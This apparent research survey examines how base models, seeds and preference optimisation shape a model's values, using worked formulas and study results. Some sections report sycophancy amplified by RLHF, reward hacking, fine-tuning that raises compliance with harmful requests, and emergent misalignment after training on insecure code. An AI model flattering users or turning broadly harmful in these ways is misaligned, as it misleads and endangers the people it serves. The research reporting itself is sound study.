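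The original difference between L and M is equivalent to a hidden reward. To end up where L does, M would need an extra reward of about 1.12 for the blunt answer. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, use the same relationship to express the difference between two base models as a reward, and find that reward models inherit such differences. When reward models inherit these differences, L and M no longer share a fixed reward, and their log-odds can move further apart.

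### One reward, opposite changes in behaviour

The log-odds result applies to particular answers, but developers usually care about kinds of answer, such as those that agree with a user's mistaken belief. Two models can write the same kind of answer very differently.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens in this case. Let $p$ be the probability that the reference model agrees with the user. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing answers, $m_0$ the average over its other answers, and $Z$ the average over all of them. Optimization then changes the probability of agreement by

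$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}.$$

All of these averages depend on what the reference model tends to write. Suppose L and M are trained with the same reward, and each initially agrees with the user half the time. Their corrections all earn a reward of 1, but L's agreeing answers are graceful and earn 2, while M's are clumsy and earn 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, L ends up agreeing 88% of the time and M 12%. A developer who had checked only the initial rate of agreement would have seen no difference between the two models.

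Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, a biased reward also has little effect on a model that almost never agrees with false beliefs. But Shapira and colleagues warn that rare answers with extremely high rewards can still dominate the average when the penalty is weak. They propose subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop agreement from increasing.

### Repeated rounds and tied rewards

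Suppose a developer makes each trained model its own new reference and trains it again on the same reward. Each round adds another 2 to both models' log-odds of giving the blunt answer, so after three rounds L gives it with probability 0.9994 and M with probability 0.994. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows that the optimum after $k$ such rounds is the same as after one round with a penalty of $\beta/k$. If the developer keeps the original reference, repeating the training doesn't change the optimum.

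Resetting the reference makes the two models behave alike, but both end up almost always giving an answer that 27% of raters disliked.

It also has no effect when rewards tie, because the last term of the log-odds formula is then zero for any $\beta$ and any number of rounds. If A and B earned equal rewards, L would still prefer A by four to one and M would still prefer B by seven to three. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) emphasises this case because developers often give every correct answer to a mathematics problem the same reward.

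Ties also occur in preferences about values, whenever raters split evenly or don't care about a difference. Training then leaves the starting model's leaning intact. Near-ties may be why standard preference data barely changed the stances of the models that Bhatia and colleagues studied.

Small differences in reward can have the opposite effect. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with a commonly used $\beta$ of 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one of two initially equally likely answers more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. Training with a weak penalty can therefore erase the initial relative probabilities of two answers if their rewards differ slightly, but it preserves them if the rewards are equal.

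Without any penalty, training can even widen an initial gap in probability between equally good answers. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse idealised gradient ascent on average reward, with one adjustable score per answer. Each answer's score changes in proportion to its current probability, so the more probable of two equally good answers gets the larger boost.

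Suppose answers A and B both earn 1 and a third answer, C, earns 0. L starts out giving A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and M starts with the probabilities of A and B swapped. By the time C has fallen to 1%, L gives A about 78% of the time and B about 21%, and M does the reverse. The change slows as C disappears, but in the limit L gives only A and M gives only B. If there were no answer worse than A and B, neither model would change.

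### Removing the reference from the optimum

Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability across answers. Their optimum is proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, so it does not depend on the reference. L and M would both give the blunt answer 73% of the time, matching the raters. In experiments, this reduced a measure of the mismatch between the model and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Much of the mismatch remained, and the researchers had to restrict the method to answers that resemble natural language.

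GX-Chen and colleagues instead adjust the reward, adding a bonus for answers that are above a quality threshold but unlikely under the reference model. This makes all answers above the threshold equally probable at the optimum, which removes the reference model's bias among them. However, equal probabilities are the wrong target if the aim is to reflect a 73% majority.

### How closely training follows the formula

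The formula describes a perfectly optimised policy, which real training only approximates. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), some common ways of implementing the KL penalty push the model in the wrong direction on average and can make training unstable. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when a network can't represent the ideal policy and $\beta$ is small, training will tend to concentrate on a few answers instead of approaching the ideal.

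In theory, resetting the reference should have the same effect as lowering $\beta$, but Ackermann and colleagues found no fixed $\beta$ that matched it in their summarization experiments. With resets, a small model's summaries beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% under a fixed penalty. They attribute the improvement to the path training takes, which leads to regions where the reward model is more accurate. Knowing the optimum is therefore not enough to predict how two models will end up.

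Some developers have also stopped using the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, such as mathematics. A model trained without it may still stay close to its starting point. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that stopping training early acts as an implicit KL penalty, and that PPO already limits how far the policy moves at each step. But the exact log-odds result doesn't necessarily hold for these implicit penalties.

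### Where gradient descent stops

Gradient descent adjusts a model's weights step by step in the direction that most reduces its error. If many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, the starting weights determine which one gradient descent reaches.

Suppose a reward model scores answers as $a$ times their bluntness plus $b$ times their brevity. Every answer in its training data has a value of 1 for both features and a target score of 1, so any weights with $a + b = 1$ fit the data. The squared error, $(a + b - 1)^2$, has the same slope for both weights, $2(a + b - 1)$. Each training step therefore changes $a$ and $b$ by the same amount, and $a - b$ stays at its initial value.

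If L starts at $(0, 0)$, it ends at $(0.5, 0.5)$. If M starts at $(3, 0)$, it ends at $(2, -1)$, because training preserves the difference of 3 between its coordinates. Both fit the training data perfectly, but L scores a short, tactful answer at 0.5 and M scores it at −1, so L rewards brevity and M penalizes it. Training on a million more answers that are both blunt and short would not change this.

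*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) explains how the starting weights affect the result in linear models with more weights than data points. Every step of gradient descent is a combination of the training inputs, so the weights can't move in any direction that the data don't cover. If training reaches a perfect fit, it reaches the one closest to the starting weights, regardless of the step size or whether each step uses a random subset of the data. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) points out that a developer can obtain any solution that fits the data by choosing the starting weights.

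This resembles preference optimization with a KL penalty. In both cases the learner moves only as far as the data or the reward requires, and training preserves some feature of the start exactly. That feature is $a - b$ for least squares and the gap in log-odds for preference optimization. Least squares keeps the learner close to its start by default, whereas the developer has to choose the KL penalty.

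This result is less certain for neural networks. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) proves it for a linear approximation to very wide two-layer networks, but says it is unclear whether gradient descent on a network finds the fit closest to its initial weights. A large language model has many more layers, and its internal features can change during training. It would still be surprising if fine-tuning reliably erased base-model features that the new data don't involve.

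### When the starting weights stop mattering

The final weights don't depend on the starting weights if the training objective is strictly convex, meaning that it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Gradient descent with small enough steps then reaches that point from any start. More varied data can make a linear model's objective strictly convex. If the training set above also contained a blunt, long answer with a target of 0.8, L and M would both end at $(0.8, 0.2)$.

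Similarly, the KL-penalised objective has exactly one best policy, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) notes. That policy doesn't depend on where the search begins, but it does depend on the reference, because the reference is part of the objective. The guarantee also covers only the probabilities of answers. A network's weights determine those probabilities in a complicated way, so gradient descent on the weights may still stop in different places.

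Explicit regularization can also produce a single end point. If the developer adds a penalty of $0.1(a^2 + b^2)$ to the squared error, both learners end at about $(0.48, 0.48)$. The penalty pulls both learners towards the same point, so it slowly shrinks the difference $a - b$, which the data don't constrain. If the penalty pulled each learner towards its own start, as a KL penalty does when each model has its own reference, M would end at about $(2.05, -0.95)$ and keep its original difference of 3. Developers often penalize large weights when they train neural networks, but the overall objective still isn't convex, so different starts can lead to different solutions.

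In classification, the initial weights can lose their influence even without a penalty on the weights. Suppose the reward model only has to label answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and some weighting of the features separates the two groups perfectly. With the usual logistic loss, larger weights always reduce the error a little more, so the weights grow forever. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that the direction of the weights approaches the same limit from any start, which gives the boundary with the widest margin between the two groups. The contribution of the initial weights remains but becomes negligible as the weights grow.

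Convergence of this kind is extremely slow, because the error shrinks in proportion to one over the logarithm of the number of steps. Suppose L and M train on one acceptable answer that is both blunt and short, with a step size of 1. The limiting direction gives the two features equal weight. L starts at $(0, 0)$ and weights them equally throughout. M starts at $(3, 0)$ and needs about 4,000 steps before its weight on brevity is half its weight on bluntness. It would need more than $10^{24}$ steps for that ratio to reach 90%.

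Real preference data only partly meet the conditions. If raters disagree about the same pair of answers, no model can fit every judgment, so the data aren't separable. A large network may be able to fit a data set with a single judgment per pair, but Soudry and colleagues prove their result for deep networks only in a restricted case. They also note that Adam, the kind of optimizer developers normally use for language models, changes which solution training favours. For AdaGrad, a related method, Gunasekar and colleagues found that the limiting direction depends on the initial conditions even when the data are separable. Fine-tuning is also short. Bhatia and colleagues' supervised stage went through the data three times, which leaves little time for a logarithmic process to erase initial differences.

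## How far apart do training runs end when only the random seed differs?

Models whose training differs only in the random seed usually score almost the same on familiar data but can behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs. Most of the evidence about values is indirect, because it comes from tests of grammar, reasoning or knowledge. A few experiments measure something closer to values: reliance on gender stereotypes, the scores of reward models, compliance with harmful requests, and emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. In these experiments, the seed often changes how strong a tendency is but seldom reverses it.

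### Equal test scores, different rules

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small added classifier. On new examples from the same source, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave the same label to 93.1% of examples on average.

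The researchers then tested the models on sentence pairs designed to catch those that assume one sentence implies another whenever it contains all the other's words. "The nurse thanked the pilot" contains the same words as "the pilot thanked the nurse", but neither implies the other. On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% for the worst model to 66.2% for the best.

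The models performed fairly consistently on five of the test's six categories. They varied widely only on the sixth, where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer. Presumably the training data contained too few such cases to settle which rule a model should learn.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on data from other sources. Underspecification produces a defect in some runs and not in others, so developers can detect it by training with several seeds. A flaw in the data can instead affect every accurate model. For example, if doctors draw ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, any model that predicts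 their diagnoses well will learn to look for ink.

D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a large version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. In one task, the models rated how similar two sentences were. The researchers measured how much closer each model rated "a woman is walking" than "a man is walking" to a sentence such as "a doctor is walking". The correlation between these gaps and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models, although all of them did the task about equally well. In a second task, working out who a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5% while the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

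All the models leaned towards the stereotype, some much further than others. The pretraining seed also mattered, especially in the pronoun task, where models that shared their pretraining tended to have similar correlations. These results are more relevant to values than the grammar tests are, because a stereotype affects how a model treats people, even though it isn't a judgment about what they want.

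### Do the runs reach the same region?

Researchers have also compared the weights of different runs directly. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a paper from 2019, describes the basic test. Make two copies of a network, train them on the same data in different orders, and then mix their final weights in varying proportions. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the final weights and $\mathcal{L}$ is the error, the height of the barrier between the runs is

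$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \Big[ \mathcal{L}\big(\alpha\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\theta_2\big) - \big(\alpha\mathcal{L}(\theta_1) + (1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big) \Big].$$

A barrier near zero means the mixtures work about as well as the two networks themselves, so the runs have reached the same low-error region. According to the survey *Model Merging* (2026), the 2019 paper found that standard vision models become stable early in training, after which the order of the remaining data no longer affects which region they end in.

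Language models were less uniform. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) applied the test to fine-tuned BERT models, including those that McCoy and colleagues had trained. The models fell into groups separated by high barriers, and the groups followed different rules. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, one group treated sentences largely as unordered collections of words, while the other used syntax.

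Longer training didn't reliably bring the groups together. When Juneja and colleagues followed models through fine-tuning on a task about duplicate questions, some models near the boundary drifted into the group that generalised better, while models near the centre of either group became more settled there. This looks like path dependence, though over a limited amount of training. Developers might therefore be able to tell early which rule a model will follow.

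However, two learners can have different values even when there is no barrier between them. In the earlier example of two reward models trained on answers that were both blunt and short, L ended with weights of $(0.5, 0.5)$ and M with $(2, -1)$. Every mixture of the two also fits the training data perfectly, because its weights still add up to 1, so there is no barrier between L and M even though L rewards brevity and M penalises it.

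### Training variance and evaluation noise

Two runs can get different test scores even if neither model is better, because a test has a limited number of questions and each model misses different ones. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, measured how much of the variation between runs comes from this noise. Jordan trained 60,000 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds, and the best and worst were 1.4 percentage points apart on the test set.

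Jordan then split the test in half. The quarter of models that did best on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 percentage points, so most of their advantage was luck.

This can be made precise. Let $V$ be the variance of the test score across runs, and $v_i$ the variance of the result on question $i$ alone. If the runs' errors on different questions were independent, the variance of the score on $n$ questions would be $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i v_i$. Any excess indicates real differences in quality between the runs, and Jordan proves that an unbiased estimate of their variance is

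$$\frac{n}{n-1}\left(V - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\right).$$

For the fully trained image classifiers, this gives a standard deviation of 0.033 percentage points, compared with 0.15 in the raw test scores.

Jordan found two exceptions. The first was unstable fine-tuning, where the real standard deviation was 2.08 points for the large version of BERT and 0.21 for the smaller one. The second was a shift between the training and test data. Across 1,000 classifiers trained on photographs, the real standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches, which supports the idea that seeds matter most on unfamiliar inputs. McCoy and colleagues' range of 0% to 66.2% is also far too wide to be evaluation noise.

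Models with similar overall accuracy can still disagree about individual cases, as Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models did. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds. On a task about word meanings, the models averaged 68.4% accuracy, but pairs of models gave the same answer to only 79% of the questions on average. Two chatbots could likewise refuse the same number of requests but refuse different ones.

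Large modern models vary between runs too. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. The three versions scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a benchmark, a wider spread than any difference they had measured between training recipes. They calculate that they would have needed about 11 seeds per recipe to reliably detect even the largest of those differences, 6.3 points.

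However, all three versions reasoned almost entirely in Greek, which every training example had demonstrated. The seed may therefore have less effect on behaviour that the data consistently show than on skills that training affects indirectly. If the same is true of values, seeds should matter least for values that the training examples express clearly and consistently.

### A lottery in pretraining

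*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* gives the most detailed account of how a pretraining seed can affect what a model later learns. Its researchers built an artificial world of 5,175 cities, divided into the Americas and the rest of the world. They trained small models on statements about relations between cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models never received the cities' coordinates, so they had to infer a map from these statements.

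The researchers trained 278 models this way, varying only the initial weights and the order of the data. The final losses were all within a 5% band. They then fine-tuned every model on a new task, calculating the angle between two lines that each connect a pair of cities. Each training question used four cities from one of two parts of the world, while the test questions mixed cities from both. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle.

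Accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, where random guessing would give 0.06. Only 62 of the 278 models scored above 0.205, the researchers' threshold for evidence that a model could relate the two parts of the world. Most of the models had still learned the fine-tuning task, with a median accuracy of 0.89 on new questions of that kind.

Pretraining loss poorly predicted which models would generalise. Of the 27 models with the lowest loss, only two were among the 15 best at the mixed questions. The researchers also fine-tuned 266 of the models from the point where each first reached the same loss, and accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

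The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed. When the researchers fine-tuned seven of the models 14 times each, the pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in accuracy. They had chosen those seven to cover the whole range of results, which probably inflated the figure. With 43 randomly chosen models and 10 fine-tuning seeds each, the share was 73.6%.

To test whether the initial weights or the data order was responsible, the researchers took the initial weights and data orders of ten models and trained a new model on every combination. A model's original score didn't predict how well its initial weights or its data order would do in other combinations, so a developer couldn't take the initial weights from a high-scoring model and expect them to work with a different data order.

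### Transferring what a lucky model learned

The researchers suspected that the models differed in their representations, the internal patterns of activity that stand for each city. They first tested this by supplying every city's true coordinates directly to a model's internal layers, which raised accuracy on the mixed questions from 0.17 to 0.90. When they assigned the same coordinates to the wrong cities, accuracy stayed at 0.17.

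They then tried to transfer a representation from one of the best models to two poor ones. During extra pretraining and then fine-tuning, they also trained the poor models' internal activity to resemble the good model's. The poor models reached accuracies of 0.28 and 0.27. When the researchers instead trained them to imitate the good model's outputs, their outputs became more similar to the good model's, but their accuracy stayed at about 0.07. Two learners' outputs can therefore become more similar on familiar inputs without the learners generalising more similarly.

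Later training also failed to make up for a gap in the pretraining data. The researchers pretrained some models on text that never related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere, then fine-tuned them on exactly those missing relations. None of 25 runs passed the 0.205 threshold. Accuracy did rise well above chance when the researchers transferred a representation from a model trained on both parts of the world together.

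The researchers partly checked these findings in Pythia, a family of open language models that includes ten pretraining runs with different seeds at each of two small sizes. They trained the models on invented facts, such as which city a person lives in and which country that city is in, and then asked which country the person lives in. For people whose country had never appeared in training, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the ten smaller models and from 0.30 to 0.54 across the larger ones.

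Transferring a representation from a strong model raised the weakest of the smaller models from 0.22 to 0.40. A control that kept the weak model close to its own original representation reached only 0.26. Among the larger models, transfers in the deep layers beat the control in 22 of 24 settings, but transfers in shallower layers added little or nothing.

The Pythia results support the claim that useful representations can be transferred, but they don't establish that representations explain the differences between seeds. The researchers chose the strong models by how well each learned when fine-tuning could change its representations only a little. One of the two they chose from the larger models scored only 0.30 under ordinary fine-tuning, and none of the ten scored lower.

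None of these results measure values. The most direct link to values is Eisenstein and colleagues' earlier finding that reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than reward models with the same pretraining. This fits the idea that some differences in learned preferences begin before a model sees any preference data.

### Reward models and harmful requests

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same human comparisons of chatbot answers, presented in different orders. To measure the learned preferences, they calculated how much higher each model scored the answer that the human rater had chosen in each pair. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores would change the raw scores that Banerjee and colleagues compared, but not these gaps.

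For most pairs of answers, the gap between the two scores was similar across the ten models, but for some pairs it varied a lot. This variation doesn't always change which answer scores higher. When a user asked for a singer's home address, refusing scored an average of 9.16 points higher than complying, with a standard deviation of 0.99 across the models. When a user wanted help with a running routine, the two answers were nearly identical. The average gap was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.22, so the higher-scoring answer probably differed between models, but every model gave the two answers similar scores.

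Across the data set, the models differed most on pairs where their average preference was strongest in either direction. Much of the variation was therefore in how strongly the models preferred one answer over the other, which still matters in preference optimization.

The models also sometimes agreed with one another but not with the human rater. For about a quarter of the training pairs, their average score favoured the answer the rater had rejected. Some of these labels were probably wrong, since reversing the labels in the most extreme cases improved a new reward model's accuracy on held-out data. When several reward models disagree with a label, a developer has some reason to check it, although a shared bias could produce the same result.

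Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small language models on two sets of ordinary instructions, using five seeds for each combination of model and instruction set. They then gave each model 440 harmful requests and counted how many it fulfilled. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more compliant whichever seed was used, even though the instructions contained nothing harmful.

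Compliance varied with the seed, most of all in a Llama model with one billion parameters, which fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. This nine-point difference overstates how much the training runs differed, because it is the largest of many comparisons and the models chose their words partly at random in this test. If each request had an independent 78% chance of success, chance alone would give every score a standard deviation of about two points. The researchers also ran the test without random word choice, but even then, models that are equally harmful overall can score differently on a set of 440 requests.

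### Emergent misalignment across seeds

In 2025, researchers reported that after being fine-tuned on code with hidden security flaws, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced this result and then tested 12 open models with two seeds each. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and had the copies complete 240 neutral sentence openings. A separate language model rated the completions from 0 to 10.

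The table shows how much worse the insecure copies scored than the secure ones, for the five models with a statistically significant effect on at least one seed.

| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

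Only two of the 12 models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect with both seeds. It isn't clear that emergent misalignment depends on the seed in the other three models in the table, because a result that is significant with one seed and not with the other doesn't show that the two seeds really differ. All ten estimates point in the same direction, and two seeds are too few to measure how much the effect varies.

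The seed also affected when misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the models during training and looked for the last one that was not yet misaligned. For Qwen3-235B, this was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. The model had learned 97% of the coding task by that point in the first run, but only 75% in the second. Stopping early can prevent misalignment, but a developer can't safely reuse one run's stopping point in the next.

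Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, asked whether training could reach a different solution that fits the narrow data equally well but behaves better elsewhere. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice, using various learning-rate schedules to push it towards different solutions. They then looked for runs that had both a lower training loss and better general behaviour than some other run. The differences they found were small and shrank as they tested the models on more answers, as you would expect from evaluation noise.

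This search covered one model and one data set, and varied the schedule instead of the seed. The researchers acknowledge that the runs may all have reached the same solution, or different solutions that share the problem. But in these runs, misalignment generally rose as the training loss fell. If that holds for other models, some of the differences between Schreiber and Goldstein's seeds may only reflect how far each run had progressed.

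Other work suggests that the details of the data matter a great deal, so chance in training can't be the whole explanation. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. The change in format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Before fine-tuning, they could also partly predict which questions would draw harmful answers by measuring how similar the model's internal representations of the questions were to its representations of the training data.

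The effect of data order can be misleading for the same reason. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. The model became misaligned in the first stage, recovered after only 40 examples of good advice, and stayed well behaved through the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, bad advice misaligned the recovered model again, so its apparent immunity had come from the difference in length.

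## Does later training erase the effects of the base model and earlier data?

Later training can overwrite a model's earlier values when the new data directly concern them, but it often leaves other differences in place. When researchers give two base models the same further training, the gap between them tends to shrink early and then stop shrinking. Most of these experiments are too short to show whether the remaining gap is permanent.

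### Love and freedom

Christian and colleagues compared ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma. A reward model can score any answer, so the researchers could ask "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and have the model score every item in its vocabulary as a reply. This gives a complete ranking of the possible replies, whereas questioning a chatbot gives only the answers it produces.

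For the main comparison, they used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They checked how highly each model ranked words from a dictionary that psychologists compiled. The dictionary includes words about agency (individual achievement), such as "freedom" and "success", and words about communion (relationships), such as "love" and "family".

The Llama reward models ranked words about achievement (agency) higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked words about relationships (communion) higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. The difference was moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers. The Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models averaged 3.7 and 2.3.

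The same lean appears in the language models from which developers built these reward models, including the versions with no training beyond pretraining. To measure it, Christian and colleagues used the hidden reward that separates two language models, $\ln q - \ln p$, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that Gemma and Llama give to a word. This number can be huge for junk that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

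$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\ln q - \ln p).$$

If Gemma gives a word a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.4, the score is about 0.35. If the probabilities are $10^{-20}$ and $10^{-12}$, the score is practically zero. When the researchers compared a small Llama with a small Gemma, "Freedom" had the highest score among about 85,500 items. "Love" came second from last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families, and the gap generally grew with model size.

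To see whether preference training removes the lean, the researchers trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant. The Llama model raised its scores for words like "families" and the Gemma model for words like "choice", but these changes didn't close the gap.

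In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, about 100,000 were enough to remove most of the difference between Llama and Gemma. The plateau in the shorter run was therefore not permanent, and on this measure the two learners don't look path-dependent.

Two other results show less convergence. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma did. Its gap with Llama didn't narrow during the 77,000-comparison run, and its gaps with both Llama and Gemma remained after 100,000 comparisons. A large gap between Llama and Gemma also remained in a family of reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. They had added a term to the training objective to preserve the base model's ability to generate text. This term may also preserve the base model's values, much as a KL penalty does, but Christian and colleagues didn't test that explanation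 separately.

The training curves come from one-word answers to a single question, and the researchers fixed the random seed, so it is unclear how much the gap would vary between repetitions. They also used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights and learning a small correction to them. Training all the weights might erase more of the base model's leaning.

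### Crossing base models with data sets

Published models usually differ in both their base model and their fine-tuning data, which makes it hard to tell which one causes a difference in behaviour. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the two by fine-tuning two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two collections of instructions with example answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. They used three seeds for each combination, which gave 12 models.

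The researchers then tested the models for 32 cognitive biases. In a test for anchoring, they asked a model to choose an allocation level, either directly or after asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. A score from −1 to 1 measured how far the answer moved towards that irrelevant number. Cognitive biases are flaws in judgment rather than values, but the experiment is still relevant here because few others vary the base model and the data independently.

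Models that shared a base had more similar biases than models that shared fine-tuning data. The average distance between two models' sets of bias scores was 1.18 if they shared a base and 1.33 if they didn't. For fine-tuning data, the distances were 1.24 and 1.28. The groups still overlapped heavily in both cases. On a standard measure that equals 1 for perfectly separate groups and is near 0 for overlapping ones, grouping by base scored 0.10 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.03.

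A base model can influence later training without showing any sign of it beforehand. One of the biases Itzhak and colleagues measured was how much a believable conclusion sways a model's judgment of a valid argument. Both base models scored close to zero before fine-tuning, but their developers' own fine-tuned versions scored −0.32 for OLMo and 0.50 for T5. When the researchers swapped the fine-tuning data, most of the OLMo models still scored negative and most of the T5 models positive.

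OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text, so the experiment can't show which of these differences is responsible. The models were also fine-tuned with LoRA, which alone may have preserved the base models' biases. But the researchers found the same grouping by base model in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned without LoRA, which makes that explanation less likely.

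Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, measured how a model balances honesty against kindness, which is closer to values. They trained two instruction-tuned models, one Llama and one Qwen, using every combination of two preference data sets and two training methods, DPO and PPO. At intervals during training, they gave each model short scenes to complete. In one, somebody asks how their cake tasted, and the scene states how many stars the person answering would privately give it. The model then chooses that person's reply from eight options, such as calling the cake "amazing" or "not amazing".

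The researchers interpreted the choices with a model from research on human politeness. It assumes that a speaker is more likely to make a remark $u$ if it has a higher value of

$$U(u) = w_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}}(u) + w_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}}(u) + w_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}(u).$$

The first term rewards conveying the speaker's true opinion, and the second rewards making the listener feel good. The third rewards appearing to strike a particular balance between the two. Fitting the weights $w$ to a language model's choices estimates how the model trades off these goals.

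The preference data moved the weights in the expected directions. Both models put more weight on information after training on UltraFeedback, which emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, than after training on HH-RLHF, which emphasises harmlessness. HH-RLHF led them to put more weight on kindness. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. But with every data set and method tested, Qwen kept a higher weight on information and a lower weight on appearances than Llama did.

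PPO did make one measure converge, the researchers' estimate of the balance that the speaker wants to project, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. It ended at about 0.7 in all four PPO runs, while DPO left Qwen near 1 and Llama more balanced. Each preference optimization run passed through the data only once, so longer training might have closed the remaining gaps.

### Why fine-tuning data can still set a model's stances

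Bhatia and colleagues seem to disagree with these studies. They found that supervised fine-tuning largely determines a model's stances on topics such as immigration. In the fine-tuning data, they estimated that about 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. Models trained on each data set moved towards its typical stance. In a sample of WildChat's neutral conversations, 62% were refusals, which the researchers trace to GPT-3.5, the older chatbot whose conversations WildChat records. A newer model fine-tuned on these conversations therefore picked up some of GPT-3.5's tendency to avoid taking sides.

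Their finding that standard preference data changed stances very little holds better for some topics than others. On climate change, training one Llama model on UltraFeedback raised the supportive share of its stances by 20 percentage points with PPO, 27 points with SimPO (a relative of DPO that doesn't use a reference model), and only one point with DPO.

The data set with a clear contrast in values contained 9,453 prompts, each with one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. The researchers trained some copies of a model to prefer the supporting answers and others to prefer the opposing ones. On abortion, DPO raised a Llama model's share of supporting answers by 84 points in the first group and its share of opposing answers by 90 points in the second. PPO changed neither share by more than a point. The researchers attribute this to PPO's KL penalty, and found that a weaker penalty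 allowed larger changes. So whether later training can overturn an earlier stance depends on the method as well as the data.

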